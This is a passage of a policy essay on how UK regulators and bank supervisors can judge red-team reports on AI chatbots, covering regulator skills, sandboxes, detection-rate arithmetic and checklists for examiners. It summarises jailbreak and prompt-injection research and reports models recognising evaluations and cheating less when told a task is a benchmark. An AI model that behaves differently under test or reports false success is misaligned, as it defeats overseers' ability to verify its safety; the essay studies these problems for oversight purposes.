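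These numbers don't show what the staff can do. Ofcom's 60 specialists might include a dozen people who already know how to attack a chatbot, or none, if most of them work on tools for finding illegal images. Headcounts also don't show whether a supervisor has to listen when a specialist says a test was too weak. A better measure would be to give examiners a red-team report with known defects and count how many they find. No regulator appears to have published such an exercise.

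### Learning beside firms

Some regulators are trying to build these skills by watching firms test their products. In April 2025 the FCA proposed AI Live Testing, a scheme for firms ready to use an AI system in real markets. The FCA names seven participants in the first group, including NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows. In spring 2026 the FCA (2026) announced a second group of eight, including Barclays, Experian, UBS and Scottish Widows again. Their projects include investment guidance, explanations of credit scores, payments by AI agents and detection of money laundering.

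The FCA's staff help with the regulatory questions. Much of the technical help comes from Advai, a London company that specialises in automated testing and assurance of AI. The firms get advice on how to evaluate a system, manage its risks and monitor it once customers are using it. According to the FCA's *AI Live Testing* page, the regulator also wants to understand the risks better to support its approach to supervision.

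The second group should finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The FCA has already used some lessons in its October examples of good and poor practice, which also drew on ordinary supervision. Until the evaluation appears, outsiders cannot tell how much the regulator's staff have learned.

The replies to the original proposal do show what firms hoped to learn. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses, 15 of them from firms the FCA regulates. Almost all the respondents pointed out that an AI system may give different answers to the same input, and said it was hard to decide how much testing was enough. They asked whether 90 per cent accuracy was enough or 95 was needed, and whether a system should match a human or do clearly better. A few doubted that firms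 could adequately validate the most capable models. A significant number wanted the FCA to promote rigorous stress tests, including tests with adversarial inputs, which are close to red teaming.

Many of these respondents were consultancies and AI companies that might sell such tests, so their enthusiasm is unsurprising. Even without commercial motives, the exchange is awkward because firms want the regulator to tell them how much testing is enough, while the regulator set up the scheme partly to learn from firms. Working together may be the only way to develop a standard, but it risks making the participants' existing practices the standard.

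Fourteen firms have taken part, all volunteers that the FCA selected. A bank that bought the cheapest red-team exercise available would be unlikely to apply. Respondents also asked the FCA to keep the scheme separate from supervision. This is reasonable because a firm will discuss its weaknesses more freely with people who won't punish it. But if the FCA keeps the two strictly separate, the examiner who later receives the bank's report may have learned nothing from the scheme. Some of the experience will also stay with Advai. The FCA could deal with both problems by rotating examiners through the scheme and having them write their own assessment of each test before they see Advai's.

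The MHRA's AI Airlock leaves more of the work to the firms. It is a regulatory sandbox, in which developers test difficult products under a regulator's supervision. The agency selected five technologies for a pilot in December 2024 and seven for a second round in October 2025. The pilot included a language model that answers clinicians' questions from official medical guidelines, and a service from Newton's Tree, the hospital monitoring company, that watches for changes in how an AI product performs.

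The developers ran the virtual and real-world tests themselves. The MHRA, NHS specialists and approved bodies worked with them on what the tests should show. The pilot covered problems that the usual evidence for medical devices addresses poorly, such as detecting invented statements in a language model's answers and noticing when a product has got worse after launch. These are mostly accidental failures, and a red team would also test what happens when somebody deliberately misleads the product.

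The Airlock therefore gives the MHRA practice in specifying tests and reading results, but not in running them. That may be the right choice for a regulator that will never have many testers. Involving the approved bodies helps too, because their assessors will read the technical files when similar products come up for certification. But assessors can't learn what an ordinary submission looks like from a dozen products chosen because they raise unusual problems, and a developer that knows the regulator is watching will probably test more carefully than usual. Real-world tests in hospitals are also difficult because research on patients needs its own approvals. The Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026) asked the MHRA's National Commission for more clarity about when work with AI counts as research.

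### Borrowing from the AI Security Institute and from other regulators

Britain has a public body, the AI Security Institute, that can run skilled red-team tests on language models. Narayan told the committee that the institute complements the regulators with a deeper understanding of models before release, and that it often speaks to Ofcom. At the same hearing, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, raised the institute's December 2025 report, in which its testers got past the safeguards of every system they examined. A bank supervisor can use this finding without any technical knowledge. If a bank's report implied that nobody could get past the safeguards of the model underneath its chatbot, the supervisor would have good reason to ask how hard the testers had tried.

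The institute's work still covers only part of what the supervisor needs. It concentrates on the most capable models and on serious harms, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and does not test individual banks' chatbots. Narayan said the institute's name change, from Safety to Security, reflected a growing concern with national security.

The institute also depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. When the government set up the institute in 2023, it promised voluntary channels for sharing information with other bodies, within privacy and data law. A developer that expected its test results to reach the FCA's enforcement staff might offer less access next time. The institute can therefore share general findings and methods much more easily than the details of a weakness in one company's model. For instance, it has released its evaluation software, Inspect, for anyone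 to use. A regulator would still need staff who could run it and interpret the output.

Narayan saw no need to put the institute on a statutory footing. He said that its access to models before release was unparalleled, and that nothing suggested a change in its design would improve it. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* that speakers at an event in Parliament disagreed and called for statutory status, along with licences for advanced AI. The institute's access may well be as good as Narayan says, but his argument does not cover the case of a supervisor who wants help with a chatbot and finds that the institute has other priorities. A statute could require the institute to help regulators, but it would need more staff to do so without neglecting its present work.

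Regulators can also borrow expertise from each other. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the FCA, Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) says the forum was formed in July 2020 and describes joint teams that share knowledge on subjects like algorithms and encryption. Breeze mentioned a one-off project on fairness in AI that included the EHRC, and said Ofcom was lucky to share an office with the ICO. These contacts could help an examiner find someone to review a red-team report. But the forum has no testing laboratory, neither the MHRA nor the EHRC is a member, and its members' specialists already have full-time jobs elsewhere.

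In finance, another possible source of help is the Bank of England's specialist team for overseeing hired attacks on banks' systems. The ICO will soon be able to make companies pay for technical reports by outside experts. William Malcolm, one of its executive directors, told the February hearing that these reports would let it look "under the hood" at how firms build and test their models. This power can give the ICO access to people who can run a test, but its own staff will still need to know enough to specify the work and judge the results.

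Singapore took a more practical route in 2025, when IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up to promote AI testing, ran a pilot that matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testers. The test of Changi Airport's chatbot was part of this pilot. Officials could see how a range of testers approached real products, and other agencies can now start from IMDA's testing guidance. But IMDA doesn't supervise banks, so the Monetary Authority of Singapore still has to decide what counts as enough testing in finance.

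In November 2025, Australia announced an AI Safety Institute with about A$30 million in funding, partly to advise existing regulators. That makes it closer to what a bank supervisor needs than an institute built around national security. But the Australian institute is much smaller than the British one, and too new for anyone to say whether regulators will ask for its help.

### One AI regulator or a shared technical unit

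If every regulator is short of the same skills, Parliament could put those skills in one place. The Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a single AI regulator in September 2026, after an inquiry that began in July 2025. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes the legal landscape as "patchy and confused", with many regulators responsible for some harms and nobody coordinating them. The committee wants an independent statutory body that would write codes of practice, monitor AI harms and punish wrongdoing. High-risk systems would need approval before use. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations, including duties on every company in the supply chain.

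At a hearing with the regulators in February, Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI to medicine. She argued that drug companies are big businesses that can do enormous good and a great deal of damage, and that no developed country would go without a medicines regulator. None of the three bodies at the hearing could approve or refuse a new AI product before launch.

Breeze replied that the comparison depends on what kind of technology AI is. Governments generally leave a general-purpose technology such as electricity to the regulators of the industries where its effects are most acute. If AI is more like a drug, it may need its own regulator. He thought Ofcom understood well what was happening in its sectors, and wanted any coordinating body to delegate to Ofcom where Ofcom had the expertise. Stephenson said that AI is "not one thing", and that the government should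 first give existing regulators enough money to do their work and cooperate. Malcolm wanted any oversight body to be independent.

Regulators have an interest in keeping their own responsibilities, so their preference for doing so shouldn't count for much by itself. But Stephenson gave an example that supports it. The tax authority tried to identify parents who were still claiming child benefit after leaving the country, and in 63 per cent of the cases they hadn't permanently left. Some had come back to Northern Ireland over the land border with the Republic, where the travel data did not record them. Others had never taken their flight. An AI specialist could test that system for weeks without thinking of the Irish border, but someone who knew the benefit and its claimants might think of it quickly.

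The comparison with medicine also has limits for chatbots. A drug company says which condition its product treats, so the regulator can judge the trials against that purpose. A language model has no such fixed purpose until a bank or a hospital gives it one, so a regulator that approved the model before release would not have judged how the bank or hospital uses it.

In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, looked at AI in the public sector. According to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI "regulatory assurance body"*, it rejected a new AI regulator because one would inevitably overlap with the existing ones. But it doubted that those regulators could cope without central guidance, and wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to provide it. The government never gave the centre the independent legal status the committee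 had hoped for, and renamed it in 2024.

Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes a stronger version, in which a central body with its own legal authority would bring the sector regulators together, perhaps by leading the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, make sure they had enough money, and fill any gaps between them. A peer quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) wanted to write common principles into statute and have businesses appoint officers responsible for AI. Common principles might make the regulators more consistent, but they wouldn't help them interpret a test report.

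Supporters of a single regulator argue that sector regulators lack both powers and expertise. The argument about powers is stronger, because hiring more specialists would not give the FCA any power over the developer of a bank's model. But Parliament could give the AI Security Institute or a new body powers over developers and leave the supervision of chatbots with the regulators that know how customers use them.

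A shared technical unit looks like a better source of expertise than a single regulator. Many of the same attack techniques work on a bank's chatbot and a hospital's, so the people who can run tests could serve several regulators. Computer Weekly counts at least 13 British regulators with responsibilities for AI, and it makes little sense for all of them to try to recruit the same few people. Interpreting red-team reports is harder to centralise. If every report went to the unit, a queue would form, and its staff would often have to ask the sector regulator whether a particular failure mattered.

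Each regulator would therefore need at least a few people of its own who could read a report, see when it needed a specialist's attention, and tell the unit what to look for. The regulators would also need a firm right to the unit's time, or its staff would drift towards whatever they found most interesting. A regulator that could call on a central unit might let its own skills decline. The EHRC, which can't afford many specialists, would probably gain the most, and Ofcom might have to lend some of its 60.

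## What a clean result shows

A clean result can come from a strong chatbot or a weak test, and the report may look much the same either way. A clean result should reassure the bank's supervisor more when the team has a higher detection rate, which is the chance that it finds a serious weakness if one exists.

Suppose the supervisor thinks, before the test, that the chatbot is as likely to have a serious flaw as not. Imagine 200 such banks, 100 with a flaw and 100 without. A team with a detection rate of 0.9 finds the flaw at 90 banks and misses it at 10. It writes 110 clean reports, 10 of them (about 9 per cent) for banks that have a flaw. A team with a detection rate of 0.2 finds only 20 flaws and writes 180 clean reports, 80 of them (about 44 per cent) for banks that have a flaw. The supervisor started at 50 per cent, so a clean report from the weaker team should barely change their estimate.

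If the supervisor starts with a one-half probability that a flaw exists, and the team's detection rate is d, the chance that a flaw remains after a clean result is (1 − d)/(2 − d). This is the chance that a flaw exists and the team misses it, ½ × (1 − d), divided by the total chance of a clean result, which also includes the ½ chance that there is no flaw. For any starting probability p, the formula is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).

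| Chance of a flaw before the test | After a clean result, d = 0.9 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 11% | 17% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% | 44% |
| 80% | 29% | 67% | 76% |

The starting estimate also matters. The AI Security Institute got past the developer's general safeguards on every system it examined, which is a reason to start above 50 per cent. But that is different from finding something that would hurt a bank's customers, so it would be a mistake to start near certainty.

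The supervisor also doesn't know the detection rate. Suppose the bank's tester is equally likely to be the strong team or the weak one. A clean report then leaves a 31 per cent chance of a flaw. It also raises the chance that the bank hired the weak team from 50 to 62 per cent, because weak teams report clean results more often. Hiring a second weak team doesn't help much. If both find nothing, the chance of a flaw is still 39 per cent, even assuming their mistakes are unrelated, but two teams that use the same software will probably miss the same things.

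A single detection rate is a simplification, because a team may be good at provoking bad mortgage advice but poor at finding leaks of account data. A supervisor would need to consider each kind of harm separately.

### Three hundred trials and a million conversations

For accidental failures, the supervisor can calculate how much a clean result shows without knowing much about the tester. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, takes the "rule of three" from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If none of n patients has suffered a complication, a surgeon can be 95 per cent confident that the risk is at most about 3/n. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the trials would very probably have produced a failure.

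Suppose the bank's testers hold 300 conversations, randomly chosen from the kinds customers really have, and the chatbot never misquotes a fee. The failure rate is probably below 3/300, or 1 per cent. If the chatbot handles a million conversations a year, up to 10,000 customers could still get a wrong fee. The test comfortably rules out a failure rate of one in fifty, but a supervisor who would tolerate only one in ten thousand would need 30,000 clean conversations to be equally confident that the rate was below that limit. Software can hold that many conversations if there is a reliable way to mark the answers.

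A single failure changes the likely range of failure rates less than a reader might expect. *First time seeing a rare event* (2023) gives an approximate range of 0.1/n to 4.7/n after one failure in n trials. For 300 trials, the upper limit rises from 10,000 wrong fees in a million conversations to about 15,700. A supervisor who approved a chatbot with no failures but rejected one with a single failure would be giving too much weight to a small difference.

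The rule assumes that the trials are independent and the probability of failure is constant, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, points out. Red teaming usually breaks these conditions. A tester who tries one idea in 300 different wordings has run something closer to one trial than 300. More importantly, attackers don't choose what to type at random. Imagine that one message in ten million makes the chatbot reveal another customer's balance. Ordinary customers would almost never send it, so 30,000 random conversations would almost certainly miss it. A criminal who found it would send it every time and might sell it to others. A random sample can estimate the failure rate among ordinary customers, which would be close to zero, but not the rate for the criminal, which would be close to 100 per cent.

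Attackers can also try again. Because a language model's answers vary, an attempt that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* calculates. A ceiling of 1 per cent might be tolerable for misquoted fees, but it offers little protection against a patient attacker. The calculation leaves out some defences available to the bank, such as making customers log in, limiting the number of messages and suspending accounts with odd activity. A test of the chatbot without those controls would not measure their benefit.

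### The same system with different testers

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a detection rate of 0.2 is plausible even for professionals, since the gap between testers can be that wide or wider.

The most direct evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which retested 12 published methods for protecting language models from misuse. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The new team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Against two of them, a standard set of prepared attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while attacks that the researchers adjusted to the defence succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. In an online contest that the team held with more than 500 participants,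 human attackers succeeded in every scenario, including those where the prepared attacks had all failed.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises a similar result from a second team, Zhan and colleagues, who re-tested eight published defences and got past each more than half the time. The main reason, as *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains, is that prepared attacks never change, while an attacker who adapts can learn where the defence is weak. A bank that buys an automated scan of known attacks is therefore mostly checking whether its chatbot resists attackers who reuse old methods.

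These re-tests overstate the threat to the bank. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, chose the attack most likely to defeat each defence, and in some cases could see inside the model. Few people who want to cheat a bank could do all that. But the defences were the same in both rounds of testing, so the change from near zero to over 90 per cent was due to the testers. A supervisor who had read only the first set of results would have badly overestimated the defences.

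A public competition in March and April 2025 shows how much the number of people and attempts matters. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from the security company Gray Swan AI and the AI Security Institute, reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 language models. The competition used 44 simulated settings, with tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support, and each model acted as an agent with its own rules and tools. An automated system judged the attempts first, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

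The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and just over 62,000, around 3.4 per cent, made an agent break its rules. A small team testing one of these agents for an afternoon could easily have found nothing, even though every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour the contestants targeted. Attacks through the chat succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions, compared with 27.1 per cent for attacks through outside material that the agent read. If the bank's chatbot reads documents that customers upload, a team that can only chat with it cannot test the more dangerous route.

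The organisers then ran the contest's best attacks again on 19 models. On the first try, the attacks produced between 20 and 60 per cent of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten tries, the rate was close to 100 per cent for most models. These attacks had already worked at least once, so the figures apply to a well-prepared team. The bank also can't assume that a more advanced model would have been more secure, because the researchers found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack.

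Those models are now old, and safeguards have improved since. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. This helps the bank, but it makes short tests less informative. An expert might have found a serious weakness in the older model in thirty minutes, but would probably have run out of time with the newer one and reported a clean result.

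### Percentages that do not compare

A supervisor might hope to work around these differences by comparing attack success rates across banks. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the rates can be compared only if they measure the same thing and do so accurately.

The paper, by Chouldechova and colleagues, compares the first condition to a medical trial. Nobody would judge a new drug by its patients' survival after two years and the old drug by survival after three. But researchers have made a similar comparison between attacks on language models. In one study, a new method had a success rate of 89 per cent and an older one 31 per cent, but the new method counted as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, whereas the older one got a single response. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues gave one model harmful requests with no special technique and let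 it answer each 50 times. It gave at least one harmful answer to 83 per cent of them. Another study had reported 88 per cent for the best purpose-built attack on that model, though it used a different system for marking the answers. If one bank's testers try each question once and another's try it 50 times, the second bank's chatbot will look much worse even if the two are identical.

The accuracy of a red-teaming result depends on who marks the answers, and the marker is often another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each fail half the time and a marker that is right about 80 per cent of the answers from both. The first system appears to fail 46 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent, because the marker tends to miss failures in the first and count acceptable answers as failures in the second.

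A marker that misses failures is especially dangerous when the result is clean. If a team provokes 90 per cent of serious flaws but its marker recognises only half of them, the team detects 45 per cent. If a serious flaw was as likely as not before testing, the chance that one remains after a clean result is then 35 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if the marker recognised every flaw the team provoked.

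The paper's criticism applies to red teaming used as measurement. Many exercises aim only to show that a failure can happen, and one harmful answer is enough for that, whatever the success rate. Even a weak team that finds a leak of account data has proved that the leak exists, but its failure to find one is little evidence that no leak exists.

### What economists would expect of the market

Ideally, banks would notice which testers are good and stop hiring the rest. Economists have studied markets where buyers struggle to do this. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives the examples of clothes, which a shopper can inspect before buying, and wine, which a shopper can judge after drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added a third kind, credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using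 them. Repairs are the usual example, because a driver whose car works again doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

If a bank's chatbot goes a year without a successful attack, the bank can't tell whether the red team was thorough or criminals were attacking other targets. A successful attack may not settle the question either, because good testers also miss things.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that an expert may do too little, do more than the customer needs, or charge for work that was never done. For the bank, the first would be a quick scan when the chatbot needed weeks of skilled attack, and the third would be the same scan at the price of the longer exercise. The paper also cites a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were.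 Experts may treat customers differently when the customers understand the work. If so, an AI developer with its own security staff would get a better test from the same firm than a bank would.

In their model, honest service is possible if, among other conditions, the customer can verify what the expert did or the expert is liable for doing too little. A driver can ask the mechanic for the old part, and a bank can ask for a record of what the testers tried. Liability is harder to arrange. After a leak, the bank would have to show that the flaw existed during the test and that a competent team would have found it. If the developer had updated the model since the test, the tester could argue that the update introduced the flaw.

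The model leaves out what may be the biggest problem in red teaming. Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately set aside differences in experts' skill and hidden differences in how hard they look for the fault. They focus mainly on what happens once the expert knows what is wrong. A red team is paid to find the fault, so skill and effort are most of what the bank is buying. A bank close to launch may also prefer a clean report to an accurate one, whereas the driver wants a working car. A thorough team costs more and is more likely to delay the launch, so good testers who can't prove they are good would lose work to cheaper ones.

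This is a prediction from theory, and it won't hold equally for every harm. If the chatbot helps criminals steal from accounts, the bank will probably have to refund its customers, so it has a strong reason to pay for a real test. If the chatbot gives a customer in arrears bad advice about repossession, the customer bears most of the loss and may never find out the advice was wrong. A supervisor should expect the market to produce weaker tests for the second kind of harm, which is the kind the Consumer Duty is meant to prevent.

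### Models that recognise a test

So far the chatbot has behaved the same way for testers as for customers, but the newest models may not. In December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), described pre-release tests of models. In 96 per cent of runs in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within months.

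Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and an informal experiment suggests that at least one model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, which peralice chose because the effect was likely to show there, so the size of the drop may not generalise.

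OpenAI's researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and the direction depended on whether the explanation was correct. A test can therefore make a model look less safe than it is, and hiding the fact that it is a test may not fix the problem.

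Some testers have declined to rely on their own clean results. According to Anthropic's published account of Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the outside testing organisation Apollo Research found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test that Apollo thought the result gave little evidence either way. When two later Claude models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, AISI could not rule out that they had behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

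In the earlier calculation, a flaw that disappears whenever the model suspects a test has a detection rate of zero, so a clean result leaves the supervisor's estimate at 50 per cent, however skilled the team. This is probably a minor problem for most of what the bank's chatbot does, because a model that misquotes a fee has usually made a mistake that it will repeat for a tester. The risk is greater if the bank lets the chatbot carry out long tasks, such as resolving a complaint, where it could take a shortcut and report that everything went well. Testers can reduce the risk by using realistic accounts and conversations, and AISI has built a tool that simulates real working conditions for the same reason. But more realistic tests take more work, and the bank's red team has only two weeks.

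### Which of these problems are peculiar to AI

An engineer could fairly object that every safety test has limits like these, and most of them do predate AI. Surgeons needed the rule of three before chatbots existed, burglars adapt to new locks, and the theory of credence goods began with repair shops. Bank supervisors already read reports from hired hackers who may have missed something. If an imperfect detection rate were a reason to ignore a test, they would have to ignore those reports too.

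Language models do make some of the problems worse. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30, so an engineer can learn about many loads from one test. Requests to a chatbot have no similar ordering, and it might refuse a blunt demand for account details but grant a polite one. Ordinary software also fails in strange ways, but the same input usually produces the same failure, so a programmer can check a repair by running the input again. If a chatbot leaked data once in every hundred attempts, a single clean retest would be almost no evidence that a repair had worked. The bank would need about 300 retests, all clean, to be reasonably sure that the repair had reduced the rate at all.

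Deciding what counts as a failure is also harder. A bridge collapse is obvious, but two experienced advisers might disagree about whether a chatbot's answer on debt was harmful. Other industries face this problem too, but they seldom leave thousands of these judgments to a machine of the same kind as the one they are testing.

The closest thing to a new problem is that a model may recognise the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it only because engineers had written software to do that, so a regulator could look for the software and punish the people responsible. A language model can behave differently under test without anyone at the bank, and perhaps without anyone at the developer, having intended it, so there may be no such code to find and nobody who knows about the behaviour.

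Finally, doctors often know roughly how many cases an established screening test misses, because researchers have followed patients and counted the missed cases. A bank supervisor rarely has such a figure for a red team. This is more because the field is young than because of the technology, and planting known flaws for testers to find could narrow the gap. The figures would need regular updating, because a team that found nine out of ten flaws in last year's chatbot may do much worse on this year's.

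## What can be checked in a red-team report without AI expertise

An examiner who cannot estimate a red team's detection rate can still find out whether the team attacked the right chatbot. Many of a test's weaknesses show up in contracts, dates and lists of harms, which bank examiners read regularly. The table sorts the contents of a red-team report by who can check them and shows where to look in the bank example.

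| What the report covers | Who can check it | How, for the bank's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Generalist | Compare the report with the bank's log of changes |
| Who tested and who paid | Generalist | Read the contract, and ask who could edit the draft |
| Access and hours | Generalist | Compare time sheets and permissions with what customers and criminals can reach |
| Harms covered | Generalist | Compare the list with complaints, fraud cases and past enforcement |
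| Rule for stopping | Generalist | Find the plan written before the test, and list every test the bank paid for |
| Repairs tested again | Generalist | Match each weakness to a repair date and a retest date |
| Quality of the attacks | Specialist | Read transcripts to see whether the testers adapted |
| Grading of answers | Specialist, helped by the examiner | Mark a sample again |
| Thresholds | Specialist, helped by the examiner | Work out whether the number of attempts supports the claim |
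| Attacks nobody tried | No report can settle it | Limit the damage a successful attack could do |
| Behaviour when the model suspects no test | No report can settle it | Monitor real conversations |
| Effect of later updates | No report can settle it | Require a new test after major changes |

### The examiner's share of the work

Suppose two testers attacked the bank's chatbot for ten working days, from 2 to 13 March. They made 2,400 attempts and found three serious weaknesses, which the bank says it has repaired. The bank launched the chatbot on 1 May and sent the report to its supervisor as a clean result.

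According to its change log, the bank connected the chatbot to account records on 7 April so that customers could ask about their balances. The testers examined the chatbot in March, when it had no balances to reveal. However skilled they were, their finding that it never revealed one is no evidence that it would keep balances private now. An examiner can discover this by comparing the two dates. The same check would have helped in construction, where one maker of insulation used on Grenfell Tower relied for years on a fire test of an earlier version of its product.

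The contract shows who did the work and who paid. The bank usually pays, so that alone means little, but the examiner can also ask whether the bank could change the draft report and whether the testers sell the bank anything else.

An examiner can easily count the days spent on red teaming, but it is harder to judge whether they were enough, because firms rarely publish how long their own exercises take. Ofcom's discussion paper *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) estimates the time needed for a hypothetical exercise in which a large social network tests a new chatbot for content that promotes eating disorders. The work takes 143 person-days, with 55 spent running the attacks and the rest on planning, analysis and writing. The bank's two testers had 20 person-days in total. The comparison is rough, because Ofcom assumed a first attempt and a chatbot that also produced images, and automated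 tools have improved since 2024. But Ofcom's exercise covered only one kind of harm, so if the bank's testers covered six, the examiner should ask what they had to leave out.

The testers' access matters as much as the hours they spent, particularly for attack routes such as uploaded documents. An examiner can check this access by asking for a list of everything the chatbot can read or do and marking which items the testers had access to.

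The examiner should check how many attempts targeted each harm, as well as which categories of harm were covered. Suppose a bank's report describes 2,400 attempts, of which 1,900 tried to provoke hate speech or violent language and 15 asked about mortgage arrears. The report can truthfully list "harmful financial advice" among the harms covered, but anyone who has read the bank's complaints would see that the testers hardly looked at the area where customers are most likely to lose their homes.

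Testers may stop when the money runs out, after a fixed number of attempts, or when they have gone some time without finding anything new. Any of these rules can be reasonable if the testers chose it beforehand. It is a bad sign if the bank could end the test whenever it liked, or if it bought several tests and submitted the most favourable one. If three teams each have an even chance of finding a serious flaw in a chatbot, and their misses are unrelated, the bank will get at least one report that misses it about 88 per cent of the time. The other two tests will appear in the bank's invoices but not in the report it submits, so the examiner should ask for a list of every red-team exercise the bank commissioned for that product.

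Finally, the examiner can check whether each of the three weaknesses has a matching repair and retest. Experts told Ofcom that firms find it hard to add safeguards after a test, and that some skip this step because they are eager to launch. The examiner can also ask the bank to repeat one of the successful attacks on the live chatbot while the examiner watches. If the attack works again, the repair has failed, but one clean retest is only weak evidence that the repair works.

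### Where the examiner needs a specialist

Reading the transcripts is the best way to judge the attacks. An examiner might notice that every conversation was one message long, but probably couldn't tell whether the techniques were out of date. Ofcom notes that models which withstand individual techniques often fail when testers combine several, so a specialist would check whether the testers did this and whether they persisted. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to fix a weakness that takes more than 20 exchanges to reach, since ordinary users seldom go that far. That may be sensible for a recipe chatbot, but someone trying to empty a bank account would keep going.

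Both people and software can make mistakes when grading a model's answers. One interviewee told Ofcom that reviewers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reading a model's output. In Ofcom's own study of hate speech detection tools, one popular tool wrongly classified 87 per cent of the real hate speech in a set of test examples. Marking answers only as safe or unsafe can also hide failures. A model that didn't understand a request looks as safe as one that refused it, but a later model that understands the request might comply. The testing company ActiveFence has used a five-point scale that separates these two cases.

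The examiner could re-mark 100 answers that the testers marked as acceptable, including any about arrears. If they disagree with ten, the report's success rates are probably too optimistic. They still need a specialist to say how the marking software behaves on the other 2,300 answers.

Ofcom recommends that testers set a safety threshold, a result beyond which they would call the model unsafe for a given harm. An examiner can check whether testers set the threshold before they had the results. Someone with statistical training has to judge whether the test was large enough to show that the model meets the threshold, especially if many of the attempts were variations on one idea.

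Even an expert couldn't fill in the remaining rows of the table. A specialist who finds nothing wrong with the report still can't say whether an attack nobody tried would succeed, or whether the chatbot behaves the same way when nothing indicates that it is being tested. The supervisor can only ask the bank to prepare for those possibilities, for example by limiting how much money the chatbot can move before a person steps in.

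### What regulators and standard setters ask to see

Most published guidance recommends things an examiner could verify. Ofcom's paper ends with ten good practices. Ofcom said it might later recommend red teaming in its codes of practice or formal guidance.

The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI on 19 October 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), describes three areas of focus: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. It advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to show evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations. Bank examiners already know these subjects well. For the chatbot, an examiner could ask whether any tester posed as a customer who was confused, bereaved or in debt, which executive accepted the remaining weaknesses, and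 how customers would get help if the bank had to switch the chatbot off.

British regulators use outside evidence in different ways. *AI Assurance* (2025), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), explains that Ofcom, in its guidance, treats independent assessments as "enhanced inputs" to a firm's own risk assessment. The Information Commissioner's Office looks for evidence of external audit or accreditation when it audits an organisation, and has sometimes asked for an independent audit during an investigation. The FCA lets firms decide whether to use assurance techniques, but holds them responsible for complying with its rules either way. An examiner can easily confirm that an outside audit took place, but this is a weak check by itself, since the invented bank would pass it.

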